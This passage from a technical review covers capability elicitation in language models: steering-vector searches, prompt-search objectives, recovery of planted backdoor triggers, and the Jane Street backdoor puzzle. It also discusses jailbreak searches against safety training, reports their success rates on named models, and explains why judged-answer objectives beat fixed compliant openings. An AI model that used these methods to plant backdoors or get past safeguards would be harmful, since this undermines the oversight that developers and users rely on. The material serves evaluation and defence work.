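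where **δ** is the steering vector. The later layers continue from the changed activations and give "dog" some probability. Gradient descent then adjusts **δ** to raise that probability, while the model's weights stay fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers.

In a 2025 progress report on finding hidden triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues chose **δ** to minimise

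−(1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln P(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, **δ**) + *λ*‖**δ**‖

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *m* prompts, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its target response, and ‖**δ**‖ is the length of the vector. The first term is the average loss, and the second penalizes length because a long vector can dominate the activations and leave the later layers with little information about the question.

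The weight *λ* can determine which vector the search selects. Suppose a vector of length 5 gives an average loss of 0.5, and one of length 20 gives 0.1. The search minimizes the loss plus *λ* times the length. If *λ* is 0.01, the totals are 0.55 and 0.30, so the search selects the long vector. If *λ* is 0.05, the totals are 0.75 and 1.10, so it selects the short one.

### Searching without a target

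This objective requires the evaluator to know which response to aim for. Mack and Turner introduced a method in 2024 that doesn't. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the search adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and looks for the direction that most changes the activations at a later layer. It maximises

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> ( Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖**h**<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, **δ**) − **h**<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, 0)‖<sup>*p*</sup> )<sup>1/*q*</sup>

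where **h**<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, **δ**) is now the later layer's activation at token *t* of prompt *x* with the vector added, and **h**<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, 0) is the same activation without it. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, this is just the sum of the squared changes. A larger *p* gives more weight to the tokens that change most. Without a fixed length, the search could often increase the total just by making the vector longer.

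Researchers look for directions with unusually large effects, hoping that these activate capabilities the later layers already have. Mack and Turner's method brought out several behaviours, including some that fine-tuning had planted. To find more than one behaviour, a search can train a series of vectors, each at right angles to the earlier ones.

However, the size of a change is a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose one vector makes the model answer in rhyme and changes the later activations by 10 units, while another of the same length makes it translate French and changes them by 6. The search will favour the rhyming vector. It might find the translation vector on its second attempt or its fiftieth, so twenty vectors that don't make the model translate are weak evidence that it can't. Some skills may barely change the later activations, since the activations behind a correct sum could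 be very similar to those behind a careless mistake.

### Recovering planted triggers

Qin and colleagues tested both kinds of search on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned to give a fixed response to certain topics. The models responded to the topic rather than an exact phrase, so any mention of fruit could trigger the first model's response. They measured how often each model gave its fixed response on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

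| Trigger | Planted response | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | A refusal to answer, because the model doesn't like fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | A warning against using pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

The searcher knew the response and had to work out the trigger using only prompts that did not contain the trigger. The plan was to find a vector that produced the response, then see which sparse autoencoder features it most resembled. If the vector pointed in the same direction as a feature for fruit, the trigger was probably fruit.

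The unsupervised searches sometimes produced a planted response, but the vectors did not work consistently across prompts and were hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues dropped these searches after they failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

The supervised searches recovered all three triggers. The most successful version built its vector from autoencoder features, using a penalty that pushed most of their weights to zero so that only a few features remained. On the model with the snow and fruit trigger, the top three features in its first vector included both snow and fruit. An ordinary supervised vector mostly matched snow and skiing, and fruit ranked ninth.

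A simpler method, which trained no vector, calculated the gradient of the loss once, averaged it over the prompts and checked which features the average matched. It found the snow half of the trigger first, then the fruit half once the prompts were about snow.

The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it, and Qin knew only the fixed response. After some tuning, the search produced a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin then wrote prompts that combined these ideas and identified the trigger from the ones that worked. The fixed response mentioned pseudoscience, which was a clue. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all their planted responses hint at the trigger, though they could still recover the fruit trigger when they searched with only the words "I won't answer".

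The same methods failed on two more realistic problems. In the first, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies could no longer safely eat bananas. They then trained four vectors to find what makes the model warn against bananas. The vectors produced warnings, but none pointed to peanuts. A plain question such as "Who should not eat bananas?" might have revealed the answer straight away.

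The second problem used the ordinary Llama model. The prompts were 14 versions of "Name two moons", and the target was "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The vectors again produced the answer, but their top ten features had nothing to do with Mars. The gradient method did slightly better. At one of the three layers it tried, it found a feature for Martian minerals, along with nine unrelated ones.

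One possible reason is that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a post from 2024, describes hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another that all make a model write code. If many vectors can also make a model talk about the moons of Mars, a search can easily find one that works but points in a very different direction from the model's representation of Mars.

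### Eliciting a skill or forcing an answer

The vectors for the moons have a more serious problem for capability testing, because every version of the question had the same answer. The search could have succeeded just by forcing the model to print that answer. Llama almost certainly knows these moons, but the vectors' success is not evidence that it does.

A strong enough vector can make a model produce very specific text. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) cites 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues in which learned vectors made a model reproduce target sentences almost perfectly.

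To tell the difference, an evaluator can train one vector and test it on many new questions with different answers. For example, the search might use 200 French words and the test another 100. A vector that forces one English word can get at most a few of the 100 right. If the model translates 80 of them with the vector and none without it, most of the skill must come from the model, because the vector is the same for every word and the search never used those translations.

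The score also needs a baseline, because a vector that forces "yes" will score 70% on a test where 70% of the answers are "yes". The evaluator can also repeat the search with the training answers shuffled, so that "chien" is paired with "bread". If the search reaches an equally low loss on these meaningless pairs, it can memorise answers, and a low loss on the correct pairs doesn't show that the model can translate.

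Even when the questions vary, a steering vector can supply the answers if they have enough in common. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took image-generating models fine-tuned to draw six fictional people, then searched for steering vectors that would make the original model do the same. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness. The original model couldn't draw these people, so the vectors must have supplied much of what it needed. A vector could do this because the same face was right for every prompt about a given person.

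If a vector passes the test, the model has the skill, but as with a soft prompt, there may not be any text that would bring it out. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to moving a muscle through a brain implant. They proved that even if a vector makes a steered activation exactly match one from a real prompt, the activations will almost surely differ at the next token. Still, a working vector is a good reason to keep looking for a prompt.

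### Recovering the gains of fine-tuning

The best evidence that activation search can bring out much of what a model can do comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program checks them, and gradient steps, normally on the model's weights, make the successful answers more likely. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed and trained only one steering vector per layer. The table gives their results on school mathematics problems from GSM8K that were not used in training.

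| Model | No training | Steering vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

They also trained and tested on MATH, a harder dataset. In all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors recovered roughly 80% or more of the gain from full fine-tuning, and in five they exceeded it.

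These vectors pass the test for forced answers, since each new problem has its own solution. But the checker counted an answer only if the model put it in a box, so the models that started near zero probably gained a lot by learning the format rather than by getting better at mathematics.

A second paper on the same method, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer idea of where the gains come from. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when it sampled each word according to its probability. Vectors at every layer raised this to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from full fine-tuning. But the original model scored 24.8% when it chose the most likely word each time, an improvement more than a third as large as the one from the vectors.

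A single vector at the last layer raised the average to 29.4%, mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues instead appended "To" to each prompt, the average rose by about three quarters as much. Testing every token in the vocabulary would also have found this prompt. Here the activation search led to an ordinary prompt that an evaluator might never think to try.

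Meral and colleagues found that steering vectors also recovered most of what image models had gained from reinforcement learning. They fitted vectors to make an unmodified model's predictions match those of a fine-tuned version. Using the same vectors for every prompt, they recovered 90% to 96% of the gain on six image models, including one trained to write requested words in its pictures. Those words changed with each prompt, so the vectors couldn't have contained them. When they instead trained vectors from zero by reinforcement learning, without the fine-tuned model's predictions, the gain slightly exceeded the fine-tuned model's on both tasks they tried.

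These experiments also work as known-answer tests, because the fine-tuned models show that better performance is possible. Steering vectors are often computed by averaging the difference between two sets of activations, here those of the fine-tuned and original models. On writing words in pictures, averaging recovered 21.5% of the gain from fine-tuning, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors. On drawing the right objects in the right arrangement, it recovered 12.2%, compared with 95.9%. An evaluator who tried only averaging would have missed most of the gain that steering could recover.

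A failed search is therefore fairly strong evidence if it uses reinforcement learning and the task resembles one of these. But such a search requires many sampled answers. Each gradient step in the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 2,048, with 16 for each of 128 problems. The method also works only if the model occasionally succeeds at the start, since otherwise there are no successful answers to make more likely. Researchers also already knew that fine-tuning would help on all of these tasks.

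### Choosing the wrong place or size

Even on these favourable tasks, a vector in the wrong place could miss much of the gain. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at the best layers reached about 40%, but those at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those at the layers on either side reached 36% and 38%. An evaluator who tried only layer 23 would have had no sign that another layer would work better. A normalisation step at the start of layer 25 rescales the activations, and this limited the vector's effect. When they added a vector just after that step, they recovered most of the lost performance.

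The choice of token positions matters too. Many searches add the vector at every token, including those the model generates, which can damage the answer. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the activations at only a few prompt tokens. With their training method, this worked better on a benchmark that tests whether steering can bring a chosen concept into a model's answers without making the model ignore the question.

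A vector can also point in the right direction but be too short. Meral and colleagues found that the averaged vectors improved the score on one measure of how much people like a picture by 0.95 points. Lengthening them to match the fitted vectors raised the improvement to 1.23 points, and the fitted vectors improved the score by 1.42.

Bao and colleagues note that some early searches fixed the vector's strength at 1 during training and got poor results. The usual remedy is to try several strengths afterwards, which can take hundreds of sample answers for each vector. Bao and colleagues instead trained the strength and direction together. To keep this stable in larger models, they used a higher learning rate for the strength and a lower one for the direction.

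### What one constant vector can do

A steering vector adds the same numbers to the model's activations on every input, but the best change may differ between inputs. Suppose the right change to an activation is +2 for one type of question and −2 for another. If both types are equally common and the loss is the squared distance from the right change, the best constant to add is zero, so the search would leave the model unchanged.

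The later layers can sometimes turn a constant into different changes for different inputs. Meral and colleagues show how this can happen in attention, the step in which each token draws information from other tokens. In their image models, tokens for parts of the picture draw on tokens for the words of the prompt. How much they do so depends on how well the picture token's query vector **q** matches each word's key vector. If a constant shift **k** moves all the word keys and everything else stays the same, then

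new odds = old odds × exp(**q** · **k** / √*d*)

where the odds are the attention that goes to words divided by the attention that goes to the picture, and *d* is the number of coordinates in **q**. Suppose two picture tokens each give 20% of their attention to words, which is odds of 0.25. If the exponent is 1 for the first token, its share rises to 40%. If it is −1 for the second, its share falls to 8%. The same shift has opposite effects because the two tokens have different queries.

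Searching activations only works if the model already computes something that separates the inputs in the right way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that the effect of a steering vector varies from one input to another and is unreliable for many behaviours.

A low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, can make a different change for each input. This flexibility makes a search less likely to miss a capability. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 adapters to find new behaviours in a version of Qwen, and only five of them corresponded to a single constant vector. Adapters also closed much of the remaining gap to full fine-tuning in several of the mathematics experiments. But a more flexible search is also more likely to teach the model a capability it lacked. When Meral and colleagues compared vectors with an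 adapter of the same size, the adapter was better at teaching the model to draw people it had never seen.

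## Objectives that do not measure the capability, and tasks with many steps

Prompt searches and activation searches both keep whatever lowers the loss. If the loss doesn't measure the capability, a search can reach the lowest possible loss and still return a prompt or activation that doesn't elicit the capability.

For a question *x*, let *C<sub>x</sub>* be the set of all acceptable answers. The model's success rate on that question is their total probability:

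success rate = Σ<sub>*y* in *C<sub>x</sub>*</sub> P(*y* | prompt, *x*)

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines correctness by meaning instead of exact wording, so "32" and "thirty-two" would both count. A model has the capability if some reasonable prompt gives it a high success rate averaged over many questions. The usual objective, however, scores only one member of the set, a reference answer *y*\*:

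loss = −ln P(*y*\* | prompt, *x*)

The difference is small when the answer is one English word, because "dog" probably has most of the probability, but it can be very large for a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

### One answer out of many

Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and the textbook solution is 100 tokens long. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 50%, the whole solution has a probability of 0.5<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup>. Nearly all of the 60% comes from other solutions, which use different words or take the steps in a different order.

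Now suppose a new prompt raises the probability of each textbook token to 60%. The loss falls from 69 to 51 and the textbook solution becomes about 80 million times as likely, but the model will still practically never write it. The success rate might rise or fall. It could fall, for example, if the textbook's terse style leads the model to skip steps it needs.

Small differences in wording also have large effects on an answer's probability. *RLPR* (2025) compares two three-token answers, one with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second answer is five times as likely as the first, although only one token differs, and a synonym could cause such a difference. Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them gives 0.54 and 0.55.

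In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these objectives on mathematics problems with short answers. They trained the weights of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, so their experiment shows how the objectives differ but not how prompt searches would perform.

| Training objective | Problems solved | Average log-probability of the reference answer |
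|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0% | −2.57 |
| Correct answers, after reasoning | 38.3% | −3.55 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer, without reasoning | 11.5% | −0.76 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer, after reasoning | 37.9% | −0.59 |

Rewarding correct answers nearly tripled the share of problems the model solved but made the reference answers less likely on average. Training on the reference answers without reasoning lowered the share of problems solved and made the reference answers more likely on average.

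The logarithm is the main cause here, since each problem had one short answer. If the probability of the right answer to one question rises from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 1%, the loss falls by 18, but the success rate rises by one percentage point. If it rises from 50% to 100%, the loss falls by 0.7 and the success rate rises by 50 points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that training for success barely penalises a model for being completely certain of a wrong answer, whereas training on log-probability penalises it heavily.

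The last row shows that a fixed answer can be a good objective if it is short and the model does its own reasoning first. Even then, the result depended on whether the model always took the most likely word or sampled words according to their probabilities. With sampling, it solved 26% of the problems, compared with 39% for the model trained on correct answers.

An evaluator can test an objective before relying on it. For a task the model is known to do, the evaluator can write twenty prompts by hand, measure the loss and success rate for each, and check whether the prompts with the lowest losses have the highest success rates.

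### Teacher forcing

The loss on a fixed string is a sum over its tokens:

−ln P(*y*\*) = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln P(*y*\*<sub>*t*</sub> | prompt, *x*, *y*\*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*\*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Each term is conditioned on all the earlier target tokens, whether or not the model would have written them. This is called teacher forcing, and it lets one forward pass score the entire string.

The summed loss gives the exact probability of the whole string, so if it is 0.1, the model will write the string about 90% of the time. But many searches report the average loss per token, which can be low even when the model almost never starts the string. Suppose the target is "REF" repeated 100 times, and the model gives the first "REF" a probability of 0.1% and each later one 99%. The average loss is only 0.08.

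zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes this problem in a search with just such a target. A low average loss often didn't lead to the output. Cutting the target to between 10 and 20 tokens helped, because the first few tokens then made up more of the average. In the example above, a ten-token target would have an average loss of 0.70 instead of 0.08.

A similar problem arises when the hard part of a solution comes early. Once the target text has supplied the right equation, the remaining tokens may be simple arithmetic. Suppose the first token of a 50-token solution determines the method and has a loss of 3, or a probability of 5%. The other 49 tokens have a loss of 0.2 each, so the total is 12.8. One prompt halves the loss on the easy tokens, which lowers the total to 7.9. Another only raises the probability of the right method to 90%, which lowers the total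 to 9.9. The search selects the first prompt because its loss is lower, although the model still picks the right method only 5% of the time with that prompt.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that teacher forcing can cause a related failure in training. On a simple planning task, two types of model did not learn to predict the next token accurately, even though the task was easy to learn by other means. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that a model can predict the easy later tokens from the correct answer so far, which it is given during training, and this leaves too little signal for learning the decisive early token.

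When the model writes by itself, it usually departs from the reference solution within a few words. The loss doesn't measure what happens after that. The model might reach the right answer by another route, or it might make a mistake and build on it.

### Scoring only the opening words

Many searches avoid long targets by scoring only the first few words of a good answer, such as "Here is the translation:". They then don't need a complete reference answer, and the opening is short enough to have a substantial probability.

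It works when the model has the skill and will use it once its response begins the right way. The word "To", which Sinii and colleagues appended to mathematics problems, seems to have been such an opening. Other openings can make the model do worse. For example, "The answer is" might lead it to commit to a number before it has done any working.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested how well safety training holds up on 200 requests that models should refuse. They compared two GCG searches with the same suffix length, number of steps and number of candidates. One search raised the probability of a fixed compliant opening. The other had the model write several answers and rewarded those that a second model judged to fulfil the request.

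| Model | Success with a fixed opening | Success with judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

On Llama 3 8B, the fixed-opening search therefore missed a suffix that works for at least 38% of the requests. In one run on Gemma, the search made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model's full answer didn't fulfil the request. Geisler and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent because lowering the loss doesn't necessarily make success more likely, so even a perfect optimiser could fail.

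The same judge model guided the search and scored the final answers, so some of the gain may come from the judge's mistakes. A second comparison, with a continuous search method, used different judges for the two jobs, and rewarding success still did better on all five models, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The new objective takes more computation per step, but on Llama 3 8B it did better than the fixed opening for most running times.

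Most of the benefit of changing the objective didn't depend on better gradients. Geisler and colleagues proposed token swaps at random, used judged answers only to choose among them, and still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Pandya and colleagues also more than doubled their number of successes on Mistral-7B by changing the objective.

A model can answer a question in full and still get it wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions, including school mathematics, and then tried eight ways of getting answers out of them. They knew how well the models did before, so they could measure how much accuracy each method lost. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of the mathematics problems. In one method, a second language model rewrites the request until the model stops refusing. With that method, Llama got only about 8% of the problems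 it answered right.

The refusals hadn't damaged the skill, since a plain instruction to answer the questions restored the original accuracy. The rewriting method tests only whether the model complies, and some rewritten requests may have obscured the question. GCG got answers about as often as another rewriting method and lost much less accuracy. An evaluator who looked only at the 8% might have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

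### When a task has many steps

If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), assuming that the errors are independent and the model can't correct them later. A prompt that seems to work well on single steps can therefore give a poor result on the whole task.

Long tasks also tend to block the gradient. Suppose a model has to find the average temperature in a data file. It writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output and answers. The gradient can't pass through the execution of the program, because the program is text and changes only by whole characters. Sampling blocks the gradient too. If a new prompt raises the probability of the word "mean" from 40% to 41%, the model usually writes the same word as before, and everything after it stays the same.

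One way around this is to optimize for a fixed piece of text that should lead to the right action. In their tests of AI agents, Hofer and colleagues found that a plain sentence announcing the action was a better target than the exact command that calls a tool, since commands are long and a single wrong character breaks them. But a model can produce that sentence without carrying out the action, so a low loss on the sentence doesn't prove success.

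Another option is to score only the final result. This measures the right thing, but the score can stay at zero while the model's performance improves. Suppose the model gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in ten billion attempts. A better prompt raises five of the steps to 90%. The model then succeeds about 59,000 times as often, but that is still about once in 170,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per prompt, both prompts will almost certainly score zero, so the scores give no basis for keeping the better one.

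### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which Sinii and colleagues used to train steering vectors, can use the final score without a gradient through the program run. It relies on the identity

gradient of the average score = average of [score × gradient of ln P(attempt)]

Both averages are over sampled attempts, and P(attempt) counts only the tokens the model wrote. Only the model's probabilities need a gradient, so the scores can come from a program, a person or another model.

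To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each attempt's score the average score of the other attempts. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. These weights steer the search towards changes that make the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every weight is zero. Adding a small constant moves the search away from the failed attempts, but not specifically towards a successful one.

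Some methods need no gradient through the tested model. *RLPrompt* (2022) trains a separate network to write a prompt one token at a time and rewards it for the finished prompt. *p1* (2026) uses a similar approach to write general instructions for a model. Its reward is very close to the definition of a capability, because it is the average result over a dataset, such as a set of mathematics questions.

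The same mathematics shows which fixed strings are safe to aim for. If *p* is the success rate on a question, then

gradient of ln *p* = Σ<sub>*y* in *C<sub>x</sub>*</sub> [P(*y*) / *p*] × gradient of ln P(*y*)

The fractions P(*y*)/*p* add up to 1, and each is the chance that a correct answer from the model is *y*. Aiming for correct answers that the model wrote itself therefore raises the success rate, at least for small changes, as *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) explains. This increase is not guaranteed when the target is a textbook answer.

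Like the searches for steering vectors, all of these methods need some early successes, which can take many attempts to find. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 700 attempts give a 50% chance of seeing a success, and a search may have to test thousands of prompts.

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* describes how to make successes more common in training by giving the model the first part of a reference solution and having it write the rest. In the ten-step example with a 10% chance per step, a model that starts after step eight succeeds 1% of the time. An evaluator who used this method in a prompt search would still have to test the final prompt without the partial solution, because the model might do well on the last two steps and still fail on the first.

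### Scoring partial progress

An evaluator can also give credit for attempts that fail. Because their judge nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1, which offered little guidance, Geisler and colleagues also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer.

For questions with a known answer, *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the model's own reasoning, replaces its final answer with the correct one, and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. If better reasoning raises that probability from 0.001% to 1%, the score improves even though nearly every attempt still fails.

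This score can reward the wrong thing when the reference is long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used it to train models on mathematical proofs. The reasoning before each proof shrank from 474 tokens to 9 for Llama and from 226 to 5 for Qwen, and the models did no better than ones trained to predict the proofs without any reasoning. The reasoning may have shrunk because longer reasoning was associated with lower scores at the start of training. Using the probability itself instead of its logarithm gave almost no improvement, because the probability of any given long proof is close to zero.

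Counting completed steps has a different weakness, which is that it can favor a prompt that never completes the task. Suppose one prompt always gets the model through six of ten steps but leads it to a dead end at the seventh. A second prompt makes it complete all ten steps 20% of the time and otherwise fail at the first. The first prompt averages six steps and the second averages two, so the search keeps the first.

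Language models are often used to judge progress, and they can rate it too highly. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each attempt from 1 to 10 for how far the agent seemed to comply with the request. On Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every successful attempt, but only 52% of the attempts it counted as successes had actually succeeded. A search guided by these ratings can stop at a prompt that doesn't work.

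### Letting a language model search

The language-model search that did better than GCG in the agent tests by Hofer and colleagues needs no gradient or fixed target. It can also use information that a single number leaves out, such as an error message showing that the model looked in the wrong folder. The next prompt can then name the right one.

How well the search works depends on the model that writes the prompts. When Hofer and colleagues looked for a single text that would work across many tasks on Qwen3-4B, the search succeeded 45% of the time with GPT-5 as the writer but only 11% with GPT-5-mini. In an early version with GPT-5-mini, 37% of the outcomes were empty prompts because the writer refused to help. A null result may therefore reflect the writer's limits more than those of the model being tested.

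A language model also tends to write prompts that look like ordinary instructions, so it would be unlikely to propose gibberish like the prompts GCG finds, even if only such a prompt worked.

### Knowing what to aim for

All of these searches need a way to recognise success. This is usually easy when testing for a known skill, since an evaluator who can't write a fast program can still time one. It is much harder when nobody knows what the model might do. Qin and colleagues already knew their target, a particular warning about bananas. Entrants in a 2023 contest to find hidden triggers received the full list of 100 planted outputs and only had to find the prompts that produced them, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*.

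In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle that gave no such list. The firm had planted backdoors in three versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Entrants had to work out both the trigger and the behaviour.

zxsimon solved most of the warm-up by finding the output first. The warm-up model was a modified version of a public Qwen model, so zxsimon subtracted the original weights from the modified ones, multiplied the difference and added it back to the original. With the change exaggerated in this way, the model began to write out the golden ratio in words, "one point six one eight", in response to an empty prompt.

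zxsimon then ran GCG with those words as the target. It quickly found short prompts that produced them, most of which contained "pi". A one-token prompt with a loss of 0.20 didn't work, but a two-token prompt with a loss of 0.04 did. tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that Jane Street later revealed the trigger to be the first 15 digits of pi, though the model often responded to any mention of pi. GCG worked well here, but it could not have started without the golden ratio, which an ordinary conversation with the model would not have suggested.

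The larger models show what can happen when the target is a wrong guess. After exaggerating some of their weight changes, zxsimon guessed that the hidden behaviours were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". GCG found prompts for all three. It did much worse when zxsimon swapped the targets between models, and it found no reliable prompts for any of them in the original DeepSeek-V3. These sensible checks suggested that each target was specific to its model, though zxsimon remained unsure about the first two.

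The guess for the first model was wrong. The model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Given a board drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next board. tushard reports that three people found the complete answer for this model and that nobody fully identified the other two. A search can therefore lower its loss and pass reasonable checks but still miss the planted behaviour.

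Other methods try to recover the target from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner first gets the model to leak some of these examples, then uses them to reconstruct the trigger.

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* found the Game of Life behaviour from the weights, after greedy searches failed. The weight changes in several early layers responded strongly to tokens containing "O" and full stops. The solver gave lists of these tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which suggested what they might mean, and then tried small boards as prompts. The behaviour disappeared when "Solve this:" came before the board.

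No single string could have been the target for this behaviour, because the correct output depends on the board. An evaluator who already suspected that the model could simulate the Game of Life could have scored whether its next board was correct, but it would have been easier to enter a board and check the output.

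## Narrow triggers and the limits of efficient search

Even a search with a good objective can have nothing to guide it when a behaviour depends on an exact combination of tokens, so that a prompt with most of the combination right scores no better than random text.

### A combination lock made of tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every question with "marzipan" if the prompt begins with "copper lantern seven", and to behave normally otherwise. Each of the three words is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000. An evaluator who knows about "marzipan" but not the trigger phrase searches for a prompt that makes that answer likely. The table gives the loss for two possible versions of the model.

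| Start of the prompt | Correct tokens | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| green table under | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| copper table under | 1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| copper lantern under | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| copper lantern seven | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In model A, each correct token lowers the loss a little. The evaluator can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best one, and then do the same for the second and third positions. This takes 150,000 evaluations, or two and a half minutes at 1,000 per second. If gradients can narrow each position to 256 candidates that always include the right token, 768 evaluations are enough.

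Model B works like a combination lock that gives no sign when two of the three numbers are right. Trying all 50,000<sup>3</sup> (1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>) combinations at the same speed would take about 4,000 years. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates. Even if each candidate began with a new combination, about one run in 490 million would find the phrase.

Restarts don't help much either. A search that starts with two correct tokens needs only one more swap, but only about one in 830 million random starting points has two correct tokens, and almost all the others are on a plateau.

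In a real network the plateau is not perfectly flat, because changing any token changes the probability of "marzipan" slightly. Words like "almond" and "cake" probably raise it, so the gradient would lead the search towards prompts about confectionery, which are no closer to "copper lantern seven". Those prompts are good enough if the evaluator only wants to see the word. Finding the phrase matters when nothing else brings out the behaviour, as might be true of a model trained to translate French only after a password.

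### How much a near miss reveals

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. If the loss starts to fall only once the first two tokens are right, the evaluator has to try up to 2.5 billion pairs, which takes 29 days at 1,000 per second. Each additional token that has to be right at the same time multiplies the search time by 50,000.

A near miss can also lower the loss by too little to stand out. Suppose a correct token lowers the loss by 0.2, while an irrelevant token changes it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. About 1,140 irrelevant tokens would then lower the loss at least as much as the correct one. Keeping that many candidates for each of the three positions leaves about 1.5 billion combinations, which would take 17 days to test. If a correct token lowered the loss by 0.3 instead, only about 67 irrelevant tokens would do as well, and testing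 the resulting 300,000 or so combinations would take five minutes.

There is little direct evidence on how much partial matches reveal in practice. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) compared searches for one-token triggers with searches for whole-word triggers on 15 models, including BERT and RoBERTa. These models turn a text into a vector for other software to classify, and a planted trigger makes them produce nearly the same vector whatever the rest of the text says. Some of the words were rare ones that the model reads as several tokens, such as "heterogenous", which becomes "het", "ero", "gen" and "ous".

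The search estimates the effect of each swap as HotFlip does, but it doesn't need to be given the vector the trigger produces. It looks for several triggers at once and favours candidates that move the vectors of different texts far from their usual positions and close to each other. The table shows the share of planted triggers it found after five rounds, for three ways of planting them. The thorough version keeps several sets of candidate triggers as it goes, while the greedy version improves each trigger separately.

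| Planting method | One token, thorough | Whole word, thorough | One token, greedy | Whole word, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 100% | 86% | 93% | 78% |
| POR-1 | 100% | 77% | 89% | 59% |
| POR-2 | 99% | 84% | 94% | 65% |

Whole words were harder to find in every case, and the gap was wider for the greedy search with all three planting methods. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the backdoor is spread across the pieces of a word, so the gradient doesn't point clearly to any one of them. However, the search also handled words differently, choosing them indirectly from a list of 7,000. The researchers say this made the optimisation harder, so the splitting may not explain the whole gap.

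The list also greatly reduced the number of candidates to test. An evaluator could try its 7,000 words one by one, whereas a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows roughly 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> four-token sequences. A search that had to assemble the words from tokens would probably have found fewer of them.

These triggers were also unusually conspicuous. Inserting trigger words into a text barely changed its vector in an ordinary BERT model (cosine similarity 0.97 between the vectors with and without them) but changed it greatly in the model with the backdoor (0.08). The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 models.

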